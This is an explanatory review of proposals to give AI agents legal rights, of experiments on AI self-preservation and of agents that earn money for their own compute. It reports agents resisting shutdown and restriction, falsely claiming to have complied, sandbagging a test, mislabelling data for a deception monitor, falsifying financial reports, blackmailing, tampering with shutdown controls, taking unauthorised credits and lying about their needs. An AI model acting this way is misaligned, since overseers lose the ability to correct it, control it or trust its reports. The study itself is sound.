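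The model ignores discounting, which is when a player values a distant trade less than one today. Salib and Goldstein write that discounting would generally just mean that more trades are needed, but it can also make attacking pay even when the trades never end. If each trade is worth 0.1% less than the one before, an endless series is worth only 3,000 units, and attacking still pays. If each is worth 0.05% less, the series is worth 6,000. An impatient agent, or one that expects its owner to replace it soon, may therefore have little reason to keep the peace.

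Even patient players need some trust. If the AI expects people to attack, it still does better by attacking first. If peaceful trade is worth 5,100 units to the AI, it should attack when it thinks there is more than about a 9% chance that people will. If trade is worth 10,000 units, it can tolerate a risk of up to 83%. Salib and Goldstein think that granting rights could build trust by showing that people intend to trade.

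As evidence that trade reduces violence, they cite research showing that Indian cities with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious conflict today. In an experiment, Israelis who received Israeli and Palestinian shares to trade became more likely to vote for peace. These findings support the general idea, but trade doesn't guarantee peace. Britain and Germany traded heavily before they went to war in 1914. The findings also may not apply to AI agents, which, unlike the people studied, might be able to copy themselves or double their abilities within a year.

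### What people would have to sell

Trade keeps the peace only while people have something to offer. Salib and Goldstein argue that people could still have something to offer even if AI were better at every job, because of what economists call comparative advantage. They imagine an AI whose goal is to find as many prime numbers as possible. It could maintain its own servers more efficiently than people can, but that would take computing time away from the search for primes. It might find more primes by paying people to do the maintenance.

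The argument depends on which resource the AI is short of. People do not need AI chips to live, so an AI short of chips can gain by hiring people. But people do need energy, so an AI short of energy would prefer to do the work itself and would have a reason to take over the power supply. Salib and Goldstein accept that private rights would no longer protect people in that case. The economist Anton Korinek proposes reserving some resources for people.

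### Would an agent with rights still cheat?

Barnett (2024), in *Consider granting AIs freedom*, makes a similar case with more emphasis on deception. An AI that fears deletion has a reason to hide any goal its owner dislikes. If the law let it pursue that goal openly, it would have less reason to hide it. Barnett's example is a paperclip-making AI of roughly human ability. If it steals, people may switch it off, and then it makes no more paperclips. Owning property would let it buy paperclips instead. He would grant such rights alongside technical controls on AI.

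One commenter on *Consider granting AIs freedom* replies that even if AIs can own property, some will gain by secretly breaking the law, wherever it sets limits. An AI that can legally own property can make more paperclips than one that can't, but it might make even more if it could also secretly start a pandemic that removed its competitors. The commenter adds that most people rarely look for ways to cheat because they badly want to fit in, and AI may not share that motive.

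Barnett answers that people with very different aims usually manage to live together, and that under well-designed laws most agents would have no strong reason to harm anyone. That seems right for agents that are likely to get caught. But as in the commenter's pandemic example, a few exceptions could be catastrophic, so agents with property rights would still need monitoring.

### Companies run by AI agents

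To punish an AI agent, a court has to know which agent did the damage, which is hard when dozens of short-lived copies from different developers work on one task. To address this, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, propose the "algorithmic corporation" or A-corp, a new kind of company owned by people and run by AI agents. It could hold property, make contracts, sue and be sued.

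The owner would give an AI manager a secret digital key. The manager could then give other agents narrower permissions, such as to spend up to $100. A public register would let a bank or shop check each permission in a fraction of a second. Courts would attribute everything signed with an A-corp's key to that A-corp, even if nobody could tell which copy of which model had acted. The manager would therefore have a reason to supervise the agents it employed.

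The law would have leverage over these agents because they need resources for almost any goal. If a court confiscates an A-corp's money, its agents can no longer buy the compute they run on. This threat can influence agents that feel no human fear, as long as they recognise that they will fail at their task without the money. Arbel and colleagues also propose eventually requiring agents that do business with the public to register, which would make it harder for an escaped copy to rent compute lawfully.

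However, the threat of losing assets deters an A-corp less when it has few of them. Suppose an agent can gain $10,000 by fraud, with a 30% chance that a court orders its A-corp to pay $50,000. The average penalty is $15,000, so a rich A-corp does better by staying honest. An A-corp with only $5,000 can lose at most $15,000, including the stolen $10,000, so its average penalty is $4,500 and the fraud is profitable. An agent like Automaton, which stops when its balance reaches zero, would be hardest to deter just before it ran out of money. Courts could hold the owner personally liable if an A-corp had too little capital, and regulators could require a deposit.

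An A-corp also gives an agent less than Salib and Goldstein's original proposal. The company's human owner could take all the profits and close it down. Arbel and colleagues suggest that an owner might let a successful agent spend some of the profits on its own goals, as a kind of salary, but the owner would not have to. So A-corps may be better at making agents answerable for damage than at giving them a reason to remain peaceful.

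### The law in late 2026

American law treats AI systems as property, with no rights or duties. An agent that holds the key to a cryptocurrency wallet can spend the money but does not legally own it.

Some US states have ruled out legal personhood for AI. A 2022 Idaho law denies it, and a 2024 Utah law forbids government bodies to grant or recognise it. A bill introduced in Ohio in 2025 would go further by barring AI systems from owning property. The European Parliament suggested in 2017 that some robots could become "electronic persons", but the EU has not created such a status.

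Company law is less restrictive. Delaware requires a corporation's directors to be human, but Wyoming and Tennessee recognise decentralised autonomous organisations, whose members can govern them through software. Arbel and colleagues regard these laws as a precedent for A-corps, which remain a proposal. They also cite the legal scholar Shawn Bayern, who argues that software can already control a company through private agreements. Laws like Idaho's might not prevent this, because the company, not the AI, would be the legal person.

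### Peace at the price of displacement

The main objection is that agents with these rights could lawfully acquire most of the world's wealth. An agent has no children to feed and never retires, so it can reinvest almost everything it earns. If AI agents started with 1% of all wealth and reinvested their entire return of 5% a year, while people reinvested a fifth of theirs, the agents would own half of everything after about 118 years. With a return of 10%, this would take about 61 years. It could happen much faster if agents could copy themselves freely, because every copy could work and save. A huge population of agents with some rights would probably demand more, perhaps including the vote, and people might lose control of the laws that protect them.

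On this view, giving AI agents rights makes a war less likely but speeds up gradual displacement, as the theory behind the proposal itself suggests. Salib and Goldstein describe a war that either side is equally likely to win. It would destroy 20% of all resources, and the winner would take the rest. Each side can expect 40% from fighting, so both would prefer an even split. But if the AI's chance of winning rose to 90%, it could expect 72% from fighting. A peaceful bargain would still be possible, but it would leave people with at most 28%.

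In *The moral argument for giving AIs autonomy*, Barnett (2025) questions whether preventing human disempowerment should be the main goal. He also distinguishes absolute from relative wealth. Suppose people own all of an economy worth 100 units. If AI agents help it grow to 10,000 units and people keep only 5%, they have 500 units and are five times as rich as before.

This is a good answer to the fear of poverty, as long as the price of things like land and electricity does not rise even faster. It is a weaker answer to the loss of authority, because people's influence over politicians, courts and the media may depend more on their share of wealth than on how much they have. People could end up living comfortably but with little say in how they are governed, like the citizens of some rich oil states.

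Arbel and colleagues reply that governments can tax A-corps, redistribute the money and keep AI out of critical sectors. In the illustration with a 5% return, an annual tax of 4% on the agents' wealth would stop their share from growing. But if Kulveit and colleagues are right about how elections lose their influence, people would need to introduce the tax while the agents still owned little.

Another option is to limit copying. Salib and Goldstein oppose giving AI a right to reproduce or improve itself, because either could quickly upset the balance of power. Barnett accepts that governments could cap the number of AI agents, but he also expects scarcity to discourage copying, since each new agent would have to pay for its resources. Scarcity would only discourage copies that earn less than they cost. Whoever makes a profitable copy would also keep the profit, while the added crowding would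 hurt everyone else.

A cap on copying would not be enough by itself, since the agents in the illustration reach half of all wealth just by saving. Limits on wealth could work, but they weaken the original argument for peace. If taxes and caps kept an agent's gains from trade below 5,000 units in Salib and Goldstein's model, the agent would again gain more from a surprise attack.

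## Do current AI agents act to keep themselves running?

In tests, some current agents resist being shut down, replaced or restricted. How often they do so depends heavily on the model and the test, and it is hard to tell whether an agent is protecting itself, its task or the people who rely on it. Whether agents resist deletion matters because a promise not to delete an agent has little value if the agent would have accepted deletion anyway.

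### How often agents resist in tests

The research assistant that kept running through a security update comes from SURVAIVAL, a benchmark that Zhang and colleagues published in November 2026. In each of its 142 scenarios, a simulated human gives an agent a decision to make about itself. In one, an agent at a hospital pharmacy has to file a safety report about its own dose checks, and filing it will get the agent deactivated. The human then stays silent, so the outcome depends only on the agent.

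Zhang and colleagues tested 15 models from six developers in 6,944 episodes. An AI judge read each conversation and its log of tool calls to decide whether the agent had shown self-preservation. A second AI judge agreed with the first in 96% of episodes. Fixed rules were used separately to check whether the step the human needed had happened.

Agents showed self-preservation in 26.4% of episodes. In 70% of these, or about 18% of all episodes, the needed step never happened.

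The resistance rate ranged from 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon to 64% for its older Gemini 3.1 Pro. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 reached 61%, while the company's Claude Opus 5.5 had one of the lowest rates. Better models did not consistently resist less. The small 2024 model gpt-4o-mini resisted less often than ten of the newer models, and Haiku 5.5 resisted more often than its predecessor, Haiku 4.5.

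Models with similar rates can also behave very differently. In 43% of its cases, Haiku 5.5 handed the decision back to the human. Zhang and colleagues count this as delay because the human had already delegated the decision, but many employers would want an agent to do that. Without those cases, Haiku's rate would fall from 61% to about 35%. Gemini 3.1 Pro's cases were more serious. It intervened directly in 46% of them, and nearly nine in ten of its cases blocked what the human needed.

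Agents resisted most when the human asked them to give up access or compute, doing so in 69% of those episodes. This kind of decision had the highest rate of resistance, or tied for it, in 13 of the 15 models. Agents resisted reporting their own faults second most often. Resistance to shutdown, which most earlier research had studied, ranked near the middle. Two of the nine kinds of decision have only two scenarios each, so one unusual scenario could change some of these rates a lot.

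Agents often resisted by doing nothing. In 35% of self-preservation cases, the agent promised to take the step but never did, and in another 9% it falsely claimed to have taken it. Anyone who read only the conversation would have thought the agent had complied. Some of these agents may simply have failed to finish, since weaker models sometimes end a conversation early.

Zhang and colleagues also reversed 12 of the scenarios, so that the agent's removal would go ahead unless the agent stopped it. Agents then objected a little more often, but they blocked the outcome in only about 16% of episodes, down from 24%.

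The researchers wrote the scenarios to bring out self-preservation, so the 26.4% is not an estimate of how often agents resist at work. In the basic scenarios, for example, the agent faces permanent deletion without a backup, nobody will review what it does, and the work will probably fail without it.

### Protecting itself, its task or other people

The reason agents gave most often for resisting was their own fate (37% of cases), followed by the task (30%) and other people (19%). To test whether these reasons affected the agents' behavior, Zhang and colleagues changed the same 12 scenarios one feature at a time. The table shows approximate results for six of the eight changes.

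| Change to the scenario | Agent blocked the outcome | Agent resisted and cited its own fate | Agent resisted and cited the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24% | 10% | 12% |
| Restriction replaces permanent deletion | 12% | 3% | 12% |
| The work can continue without the agent | 16% | 10% | 6% |
| The human asks for each step in turn | 17% | 10% | 6% |
| The human puts the people at risk first | 17% | 11% | 6% |
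| A better successor is available | 19% | 9% | 9% |
| An outside reviewer gets the full log | 20% | 10% | 9% |

On average, a milder threat to the agent reduced only the blocking that agents explained by citing their own fate, while a reliable fallback reduced only the blocking they explained by citing the task. This suggests that the stated reasons are at least partly informative, and that agents resist for at least two different reasons. However, the effects differed greatly between models. Replacing deletion with restriction cut Haiku 5.5's blocking by 39 percentage points but barely changed Gemini 3.1 Pro's.

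The last two rows show drops in blocking that could be due to chance. The result for the outside reviewer is a little surprising, because an agent carefully planning its survival should behave much better when somebody will read the full log.

Four other comparisons kept the decision the same but changed who would be affected. In the first, an agent labelled transcripts for training a system that detects deception. It mislabelled deceptive transcripts in 21% of episodes when the system would monitor the agent itself, and in 7% when it would monitor another agent or a human employee. In the second, agents took a short knowledge test. They deliberately gave wrong answers in 24% of episodes when a high score would lead to their replacement and deletion, and in 5% when the score changed nothing. These two results are the study's best evidence that agents sometimes resist because they themselves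 are affected.

The third comparison suggests that an agent may resist deletion to protect someone else's data. A coding agent that had to uninstall itself and delete its memory resisted in 10% of episodes. This rose to 54% when the memory held a free clinic's notes that existed nowhere else. The agent could have told the human about the notes, so Zhang and colleagues count keeping the memory as self-preservation. But if an employee refused to shred a clinic's only records, most people would assume that the employee was trying to protect the records.

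In the fourth, an agent had to mark which services should survive a cost cut, and one service did not qualify under the rules. Agents protected that service in 64% of episodes when it was an ordinary tool and in 51% when it was the agent itself. The difference could be chance (p = 0.07), so it doesn't show that agents protect tools more readily than themselves. Without the ordinary tool for comparison, the 51% would have looked like strong evidence of self-interest.

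Agents may also understate their self-interest. Zhang and colleagues could read the written reasoning of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, which humans in the scenarios could not see. The model acted to preserve itself in 79 cases. In 35 of them, its reasoning was mainly about its own survival, but it told the human so in only 17 of those 35. Self-interest could therefore have motivated agents in more than the 37% of cases in which they cited their own fate.

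### Do "inner thoughts" reveal a motive?

*Survive at All Costs*, published in March 2026, begins with an experiment on fraud. The researchers had four models play a company's financial manager and told them that the board would replace them if the company made consecutive losses. They added a secret note saying that nobody would monitor what the agent did with the raw data. Each model wrote five years of annual reports, and the researchers repeated this five times.

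In all 20 runs, the agents correctly reported the company's profits for the first two years. The company then lost money for three years. Agents reported a false profit in 7 of the 20 runs in the first of those years, 10 in the second and 14 in the third, and they often changed the raw data to match. When the researchers asked about this afterwards, three of the four models denied changing anything.

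The experiment had no control condition in which the company was losing money but did not threaten to replace its agent, so it is impossible to tell how much of the fraud came from the threat and how much from trying to please a board that wanted profits. The models did mention the threat in their reasoning. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote, "I had to, or I would have been decommissioned," but the researchers had put that idea in the instructions.

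The benchmark in the same paper has 1,000 cases covering 20 fields of work, 10 roles for the AI and five kinds of crisis. In each case, the model can either behave ethically and probably face shutdown, or harm society to protect itself. It chooses twice, once in "superficial" thoughts that users see and once in secret "inner" thoughts. GPT-5-Chat chose to protect itself in 0.9% of its superficial answers and 92.7% of its inner ones.

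This looks alarming, but the request itself implies that the model has a secret that differs from what it tells people, so the model may simply invent one. The researchers also asked three small models for a single choice, with no mention of inner thoughts:

| Model | Protects itself in its "inner" choice | Protects itself when it makes a single choice | Single choice after a plea to fulfil its mission |
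|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 25.8% | 8.2% | 46.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 45.9% | 4.1% | 9.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 14.0% | 6.3% | 14.1% |

All three models protected themselves much less often when they made only one choice. The plea in the last column told the model that nothing mattered more than its mission and that it would be useless once shut down. This plea raised the rate of self-protection for all three, most of all for Qwen3-8B.

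Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking showed the opposite pattern to GPT-5-Chat, protecting itself in 25.3% of its superficial answers and only 1.3% of its inner ones. The two labels seem more likely to prompt different kinds of writing than to reveal hidden motives, because if they did reveal motives, this model would be pretending to be more self-protective than it is. The paper acknowledges that there is no agreed way to uncover a model's real thoughts, and that asking for inner thoughts can itself turn answers malicious.

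In a further experiment, the researchers found a pattern of internal activity in the three small models that was stronger when a model chose to protect itself. Suppressing the pattern made such choices rarer, and strengthening it made them more common. The finding might help developers detect or reduce the behaviour. But a model that was only playing a character who wants to live would presumably show the same pattern, so the experiment cannot tell us whether a model was role-playing or had a motive of its own.

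SURVIVAL did not ask for secret thoughts, but role-play could still explain some of its results. Two of the three models whose reasoning Zhang and colleagues could read, Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-27B, wrote in at least 95% of episodes that they were probably in a test. They still showed self-preservation in 29% and 48% of episodes. When the researchers told agents that they were being evaluated, the rate fell only from 68% to 60%. Zhang and colleagues conclude that awareness of being tested is unlikely to be the main cause of the behavior. That seems right, but role-play doesn't require believing that the situation is real. The researchers suspect that Qwen3.8-27B was playing its assigned role, because it kept referring to the goal in its instructions.

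Agents blocked the outcome about six percentage points less often when the researchers exaggerated its consequences into a disaster. This counts against a simple version of the role-play explanation, because agents that were just following the drama of the story should resist more when the story is more dramatic.

Agents can do damage even if they are only role-playing, so the cause of their misbehavior matters mainly for predicting when it will happen. If the cause is role-play, agents should misbehave mostly in situations that resemble stories about threatened machines, and rewording their instructions may be enough to stop it. A motive of the model's own would be harder to remove this way.

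### Simulated worlds

Some researchers run agents in artificial worlds where the agents can die. *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (Masumori and Ikegami, 2025) used a grid world modelled on Sugarscape, a classic simulation from the 1990s. Agents could gather energy, share it, reproduce or kill one another. The researchers never told them to survive, but did tell them that they would die if they ran out of energy and that they could kill others to get more. The agents ran on models from 2024 and 2025.

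In one experiment, two agents started next to each other with little energy and no source of more. GPT-4o attacked in 83.3% of trials. When the agents were told in one extra sentence that they were players in a simulation game, GPT-4o attacked in 16.7%. Masumori and Ikegami do not state the number of trials, but their percentages and standard deviations are consistent with six trials per model and condition. If so, GPT-4o attacked in five of six trials without the extra sentence and one of six with it, and a gap at least that large would occur by chance about 8% of the time.

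Masumori and Ikegami think the drop may mean that GPT-4o had a genuine survival instinct, because it was less aggressive when told it was playing a game. One could equally argue that an instinct should not mostly disappear because of one added sentence. Among other models in the same situation, GPT-4.1 never attacked, Gemini 2.5 Pro attacked in half of the trials with either wording, and Claude 3.5 Haiku gave away energy in 83.3% of trials even though it was running out.

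In another experiment, agents were told to fetch a treasure. GPT-4o always followed the instruction when the route was safe, but only a third of the time when the route crossed an area of lethal poison. It may have turned back because a dead agent can't fetch anything, so this isn't necessarily evidence of a survival instinct. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which are among the more capable models, walked into the poison every time, following the instruction to their own simulated deaths.

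*Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) describes a much longer simulation by the company Emergence AI. The company placed ten agents in a virtual town for 15 days, gave them more than 120 tools and let them vote on new laws. Agents needed credits to recharge their energy. The company told them that they would die if their energy reached zero, and it listed living among their ultimate goals. The simulation therefore shows what agents do when their designers tell them to survive, but it can't show whether they would try to survive without those instructions.

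Many of the agents died. All ten survived in a town that ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and in another that ran on Gemini 3 Flash. All ten died within four days in the Grok 4.1 Fast town, and GPT-5-mini's agents also died out. Three agents survived in a town that mixed the four models. According to IBTimes UK's *Grok AI Caused Total Societal Collapse in Just Four Days*, GPT-5-mini's agents neglected their survival needs. This suggests that they had no strong survival drive, though a lack of ability may also explain it, since the company chose cheap models rather than each developer's best.

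Violence had no obvious connection with survival. Fortune (2026) reported 183 crimes in the Grok town, where everyone died, and Gizmodo reported 683 in the Gemini town, where everyone lived. The Claude town had no violence, theft or arson.

However, some Claude agents lied about their needs. They told others that they had no credits left and would soon shut down when, according to the records, they still had credits. Akkil and colleagues confirmed 18 such claims in the Claude town, seven in the mixed town, four in the Grok town and three in the Gemini town. They counted a claim once for every agent that received it, so there were fewer separate lies. These agents exaggerated the danger to themselves to try to get resources, which could become a problem wherever real agents share a limited supply of compute.

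The published figures come from one run of each town. Akkil and colleagues report that repeated runs had similar overall outcomes but different numbers, and they warn against using the results to rank the models.

### Threats and shortcuts in ordinary work

The best-known tests date from 2025. In one, researchers at Anthropic had models work at a fictional company, where the models found emails describing a plan to replace them. Some used blackmail. Zhang and colleagues note that Claude Opus 4 blackmailed in 55.1% of runs when it wrote that the events were real, but in 6.5% when it wrote that they were a test. In another test, the research group Palisade found that some models sabotaged a shutdown script before finishing their task. Other researchers attributed much of this to unclear instructions. Clearer instructions reduced the sabotage in most models but did not eliminate it.

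*Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested ten models on seven tasks that resemble ordinary office work and were designed to avoid drama and ambiguity. Each task had an approved procedure and a shortcut that usually broke the rules. For example, an agent with a budget shortfall could reduce its services and request an extension, or take credits from another team without permission. In another task, an agent had to submit its analyses before its machine went out of service, but could tamper with the shutdown controls to keep the machine running.

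The agents took a shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs, or 5.1%. Two Gemini models accounted for 57 of those runs, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 took no shortcuts. Many of the shortcuts, such as taking another team's credits, did nothing to keep the agent running, so the 5.1% does not measure how often the agents acted to preserve themselves.

Making the approved procedure impossible had by far the largest effect, raising the number of shortcuts from 4 in 210 runs to 37 in 210. Telling agents that their task was critical made no difference. Adding a notice that the agent faced termination led to one fewer shortcut in 210 runs.

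The agents seem to have taken shortcuts mainly to get their work done. When the rules allowed the shortcut, agents took it in about 8% of runs if it helped with the task and in less than 1% if it was useless. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues also reviewed the 86 cases and found that 83 were consistent with taking a shortcut to complete the task. In 74 of those, the agent had tried the approved procedure first.

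SURVAIVAL and *Instrumental Choices* put agents in very different positions, which may explain why the result for the termination notice seems to conflict with SURVAIVAL, where the severity of the threat mattered more than anything else. In SURVAIVAL, doing what the human needed got the agent deleted or restricted. In *Instrumental Choices*, agents that got the termination notice could still use the approved procedure. Agents with this option almost always finished the task, so even a survival-driven agent had little reason to cheat. The experiment never combined the notice with a blocked procedure, which would have been a harder test.

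Simple measures made agents less likely to take the shortcut when the approved procedure was blocked. In a follow-up with the two Gemini models, agents took it in 13 of 18 runs. A reminder of the policy reduced this to 4 of 18, as did an official way to report being stuck. The samples are small, but an agent that stops after a reminder is probably not determined to take the shortcut.

### From tests to real deployments

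None of these experiments measured how often agents resist in real companies, and Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues warn against treating their rates as estimates of risk in deployment. Averaging the rates would not produce such an estimate either, because they cover different behaviors, such as filing a safety report late and borrowing another team's budget, and because the researchers chose how much pressure to apply. The attack on Hugging Face was real, but Boudry points out that there is no evidence that the agents involved resisted shutdown.

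How often agents resist in practice would depend on how many decisions they face about themselves and how likely they are to resist in each one. Suppose a company's agents make a million decisions a year, and 100 of these are about giving up their own access or handing over to a replacement. Agents that resist in 4% of those cases would do so four times a year, and agents that resist in 64% would do so 64 times. Both numbers are tiny compared with a million, but the company would take work and compute back from its agents through those 100 decisions, so even rare resistance could matter a great deal.

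No single cause explains all of these results. The transcript and knowledge-test comparisons are hard to explain unless the agents are somewhat sensitive to what happens to them. The clinic's notes and most of the office shortcuts have more to do with the task or other people, and the "inner thoughts" results probably come largely from role-play. So far, the experiments have not shown that any of these models is survival-driven in ordinary work, which would require its behaviour to favour its own continuation regularly. Gemini 3.1 Pro comes closest in SURVAIVAL, but its shortcuts in *Instrumental Choices* are weak evidence of a survival drive, since almost all the shortcuts in that study served the task.

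The causes also call for different remedies. Zhang and colleagues suggest restricting an agent instead of deleting it if it is acting to protect itself, and arranging a working fallback if it is acting to protect its task. They also recommend keeping logs that agents cannot alter, and advise against relying on agents to assess themselves. A company can avoid many of these situations by having a person revoke an agent's access instead of asking the agent to give it up, provided the company still employs someone who knows how to do the agent's work.

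## Can AI agents obtain and pay for their own compute?

A company can easily cut off an agent that runs on the company's own machines. An agent that earned its own money and rented its own servers would be harder to stop, because it could keep running after its owner lost interest. AI agents can already hold money and spend it on compute, but so far they have been much worse at earning it.

### How Automaton works

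Conway Research released Automaton in February 2026 and describes it as the first AI that can earn its own existence. When an Automaton agent starts, it creates a cryptocurrency wallet, registers for access to servers and begins to follow its "genesis prompt", the instructions its creator wrote. It then runs in repeated turns. In each turn, a language model receives the agent's identity, balance and history, decides what to do, calls a tool such as the command line and gets the result. Between turns, a simpler program checks the balance and runs scheduled tasks.

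The agent's balance determines how much computing it uses:

| Level | What the agent does |
|---|---|
| Normal | Uses one of the best available models and wakes up often |
| Low compute | Switches to a cheaper model, wakes up less often and drops less important tasks |
| Critical | Uses as little computing as possible and looks for any way to make money |
| Dead | Stops, because the balance is zero |

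These levels make the money last longer, but an agent low on funds has to use a weaker model to look for customers.

An agent that does well can copy itself. It rents another server, puts money into a new wallet, writes instructions for the new agent and starts it. Parent and child can exchange messages, but each has to pay its own expenses from its own wallet. Since the parent writes new instructions each time, selection could act on the differences between copies.

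Every agent and every copy also gets three rules that it cannot edit, although it can edit its own code. It must not harm, deceive or steal from anyone, even if it has to stop running as a result. It may earn money only through honest work, and its creator has the right to inspect everything it does. Blocking edits to the rules is a sensible precaution, but it doesn't prevent an agent from breaking them, and an agent looking for "any path to revenue" at the critical level may have an incentive to do so.

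Automaton is less independent than it sounds. Its agents run on Conway Cloud, which also sells them access to models from companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI. An agent's creator can also add money to its wallet with a single command, so an agent that has run for months has not necessarily earned enough to cover its expenses.

### What such agents have earned

In an interview that month, Automaton's founder, Sigil Wen, said that thousands of agents were already running, that they used up $1,000 of server credits within minutes, and that he had maxed out his personal credit cards to keep up (TBPN Digest, *Sigil Wen's Web 4.0*, 2026). If so, much of the money the agents spent was Wen's. He was vague about what they earned, explaining that agents with a profitable strategy would not reveal it, just as human traders don't. This is reasonable, but it means that nobody can check his claim.

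Users report much worse results. In *An AI Agent Spent $39 and Earned $0. The Engineering Was Real*, vmxd describes a 14-day run of a program with the same sales pitch as Automaton. The agent completed 276 goals, spent $39.26 on running its model and earned nothing. Many of its goals were similar to "Create live proposal batch #265", so it was mostly writing unsolicited sales proposals.

An agent called Fortune Cat, which says it runs on Conway Cloud, published its own account, *Surviving as an AI Agent*, under the name Tiphis. The account lists ways of making money that "actually work" but gives no income figure, and it ends with a request for tips. Fortune Cat had about $7.61 left. It had started 371 other agents, all of which had stopped, though it had meant many to run only briefly.

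The most careful evidence comes from *OpenLife* (Masumori, Doi and colleagues, 2026), which ran six agents on the open internet for about twelve weeks. Each agent had a long-term memory and a budget, and running out of money counted as death. The software used to build the agents originally included the instruction "do not pursue self-preservation, replication, resource acquisition, or power-seeking". The researchers removed this instruction and told the agents that they were artificial life. The agents then started far more activities without prompting, although the researchers made other changes around the same time.

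No agent earned enough from this activity to keep going after the starting balance of $600 ran out, so the researchers gave the agents an allowance of $15 a day. Then, on day 85, a stranger paid $5, equal to eight hours of the allowance, for a book of essays that one agent, sami, had written and put on sale. This was the first money any agent had earned outside tasks the researchers set.

Sami's own blog gives different figures. *79 Days, $2,370 Spent, $50 Earned* (samiopenlife) reports that the $50 came from a single programming job in the second week. The $2,370 is exactly 79 times the $30 daily budget stated on the blog, so the agent probably calculated it instead of adding up its bills. If both figures are right, sami earned about 2% of what it spent.

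In *My AI Agent Finally Made Money*, agenthustler describes a similarly small success, in which a developer's agent made $6.74 after 41 days and more than 200 runs. *The Graveyard*, from the platform build or die, lists 66 agents that have stopped, but users switched some of them off, and the list does not show how many others are still running.

A few agents have apparently done much better. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao et al., 2026) cites a builder who says that an agent earned about $200 in a week by publishing more than 2,000 blog posts. It also discusses Truth Terminal, a chatbot with its own social media account and cryptocurrency wallet, which a BBC headline called a "crypto millionaire". But the paper notes that most agents of this kind depend on issuing joke cryptocurrencies, which can make a famous chatbot rich but is unlikely to work for thousands of unknown agents at once.

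### Doing a job and finding one

Lack of skill is becoming less of an obstacle to agents earning money for their own compute. Qu and colleagues, writing in April 2026, cite the Remote Labor Index, which gives agents real freelance projects and measures how often their work is at least as good as a professional's. The best agent in the results they cite scored 2.5%. By November, Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 41.3%.

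However, the index tests agents on projects that somebody already wants. An independent agent also has to find a customer, agree on a price and get paid. Masumori and colleagues identify this as the main weakness of their own agents, which were good at solving problems that people gave them but much worse at finding problems they could solve to keep themselves running. Their agents used models from early 2026 or before, so newer agents may do better. In an AI Digest experiment in July 2026, 22 agents pursued different goals, and one that ran on Claude Fable 5 sold its first piece of merchandise within 90 minutes. This is a hint of improvement, but one sale is weak evidence that an agent can earn a living.

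### The economics of a self-funding agent

Qu and colleagues call an agent self-funding if its expected income at least covers its operating costs over some period:

E[*R*] ≥ *C*

Here *R* is the agent's income, and *C* is what it pays to run its model, use tools, rent servers, process payments and repeat failed attempts.

Suppose an agent costs $20 a day to run and earns $25. It saves $5 a day, so it can pay for a $200 copy of itself after 40 days. If every copy does equally well, the number of agents doubles every 40 days, and one agent becomes 256 after 320 days. These dollar figures are made up, but the running cost is realistic, since Qu and colleagues cite a model that costs about $1 an hour.

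This can't continue for long if demand for their work is limited. Suppose customers spend a total of $10,000 a day on it. That is enough for 400 agents to earn $25 each, but any more agents would have to share the same money.

| Number of agents | Income per agent per day | Saved per day | Days to pay for a copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | $25 | $5 | 40 |
| 455 | about $22 | $2 | 100 |
| 476 | about $21 | $1 | 200 |
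| 500 | $20 | nothing | never |

Growth stops at 500 agents. Each agent then earns just enough to cover its running costs and can't save, so a slow week would shut down any agent without a reserve. If compute became a quarter cheaper, the limit would rise to about 667 agents, but they would soon be back to earning only enough to keep running.

Agents that barely break even might also be more dangerous. Qu and colleagues worry that an agent trying to keep up its income may discover that spam or fraud pays better than honest work. If fraud brought in even $2 a day more after any penalties, then among 500 such agents, only the dishonest ones could save money to pay for copies of themselves.

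Even without regulation, an owner can prevent growth by taking the $5 a day as profit, so that the agent never saves enough for a copy. Qu and colleagues describe three arrangements: each copy keeps its own money, all copies share a wallet with the developer, or each copy pays the developer a kind of tax. They expect the two that benefit the developer to appear first. The first self-funding agents may therefore have human owners who profit from them and so have a reason to keep them running.

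### How well agents run businesses

An agent might earn money more easily if people gave it a business to run. The best-known test began in 2025, when the company Andon Labs installed an AI-operated vending machine in Anthropic's San Francisco office (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine*). The agent, Claudius, ran on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It lost money, and employees persuaded it to sell tungsten cubes for a small fraction of their value, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence*.

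In the second phase of the Project Vend experiment, Claudius ran on better models and had better tools, including software to track customers. Anthropic reports that loss-making weeks largely disappeared while the project expanded to New York and London. This is an improvement, but the machines served Anthropic's own offices and Anthropic supplied the model. To support itself, Claudius would have to find customers elsewhere and pay the market price for its own computing.

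An agent needs to be good at keeping money as well as earning it. Wall Street Journal reporters manipulated another AI-run vending machine into giving away its whole stock, and it went bankrupt, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). One of the OpenLife agents was similarly gullible, accepting a login key from an unsolicited email and running a command with it before checking who had sent it.

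Andon Labs has since moved on to whole shops. Bloomberg's *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles* (2026) describes Andon Market in San Francisco, where an agent named Luna chooses the products and sets the prices. Early on, the shop's sales totalled only $2,000, less than a month's pay for one full-time worker on the city's minimum wage. One of Andon Labs' founders, quoted in *When an AI Agent Opens a New Store*, said that Luna could do each task individually but might lack something "more strategic" that a shop needs to make a profit.

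Luna also employs people. In August 2026, it recommended dismissing a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that Luna had forgotten the lateness policy it had written. Humans reviewed the decision and carried it out (Pandey, 2026, *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store*). The following month, Slashdot relayed a local reporter's account of visiting the store, with a headline that included "No Customers, Nothing Useful, And Losing Money Fast".

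*Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) describes similar problems at Andon Labs' café. Its agent, Mona, ordered 120 eggs although the café had no stove, then suggested cooking them in a high-speed oven. Staff had to point out that the eggs would probably explode. Mona also bought 22.5 kg of canned tomatoes for fresh sandwiches.

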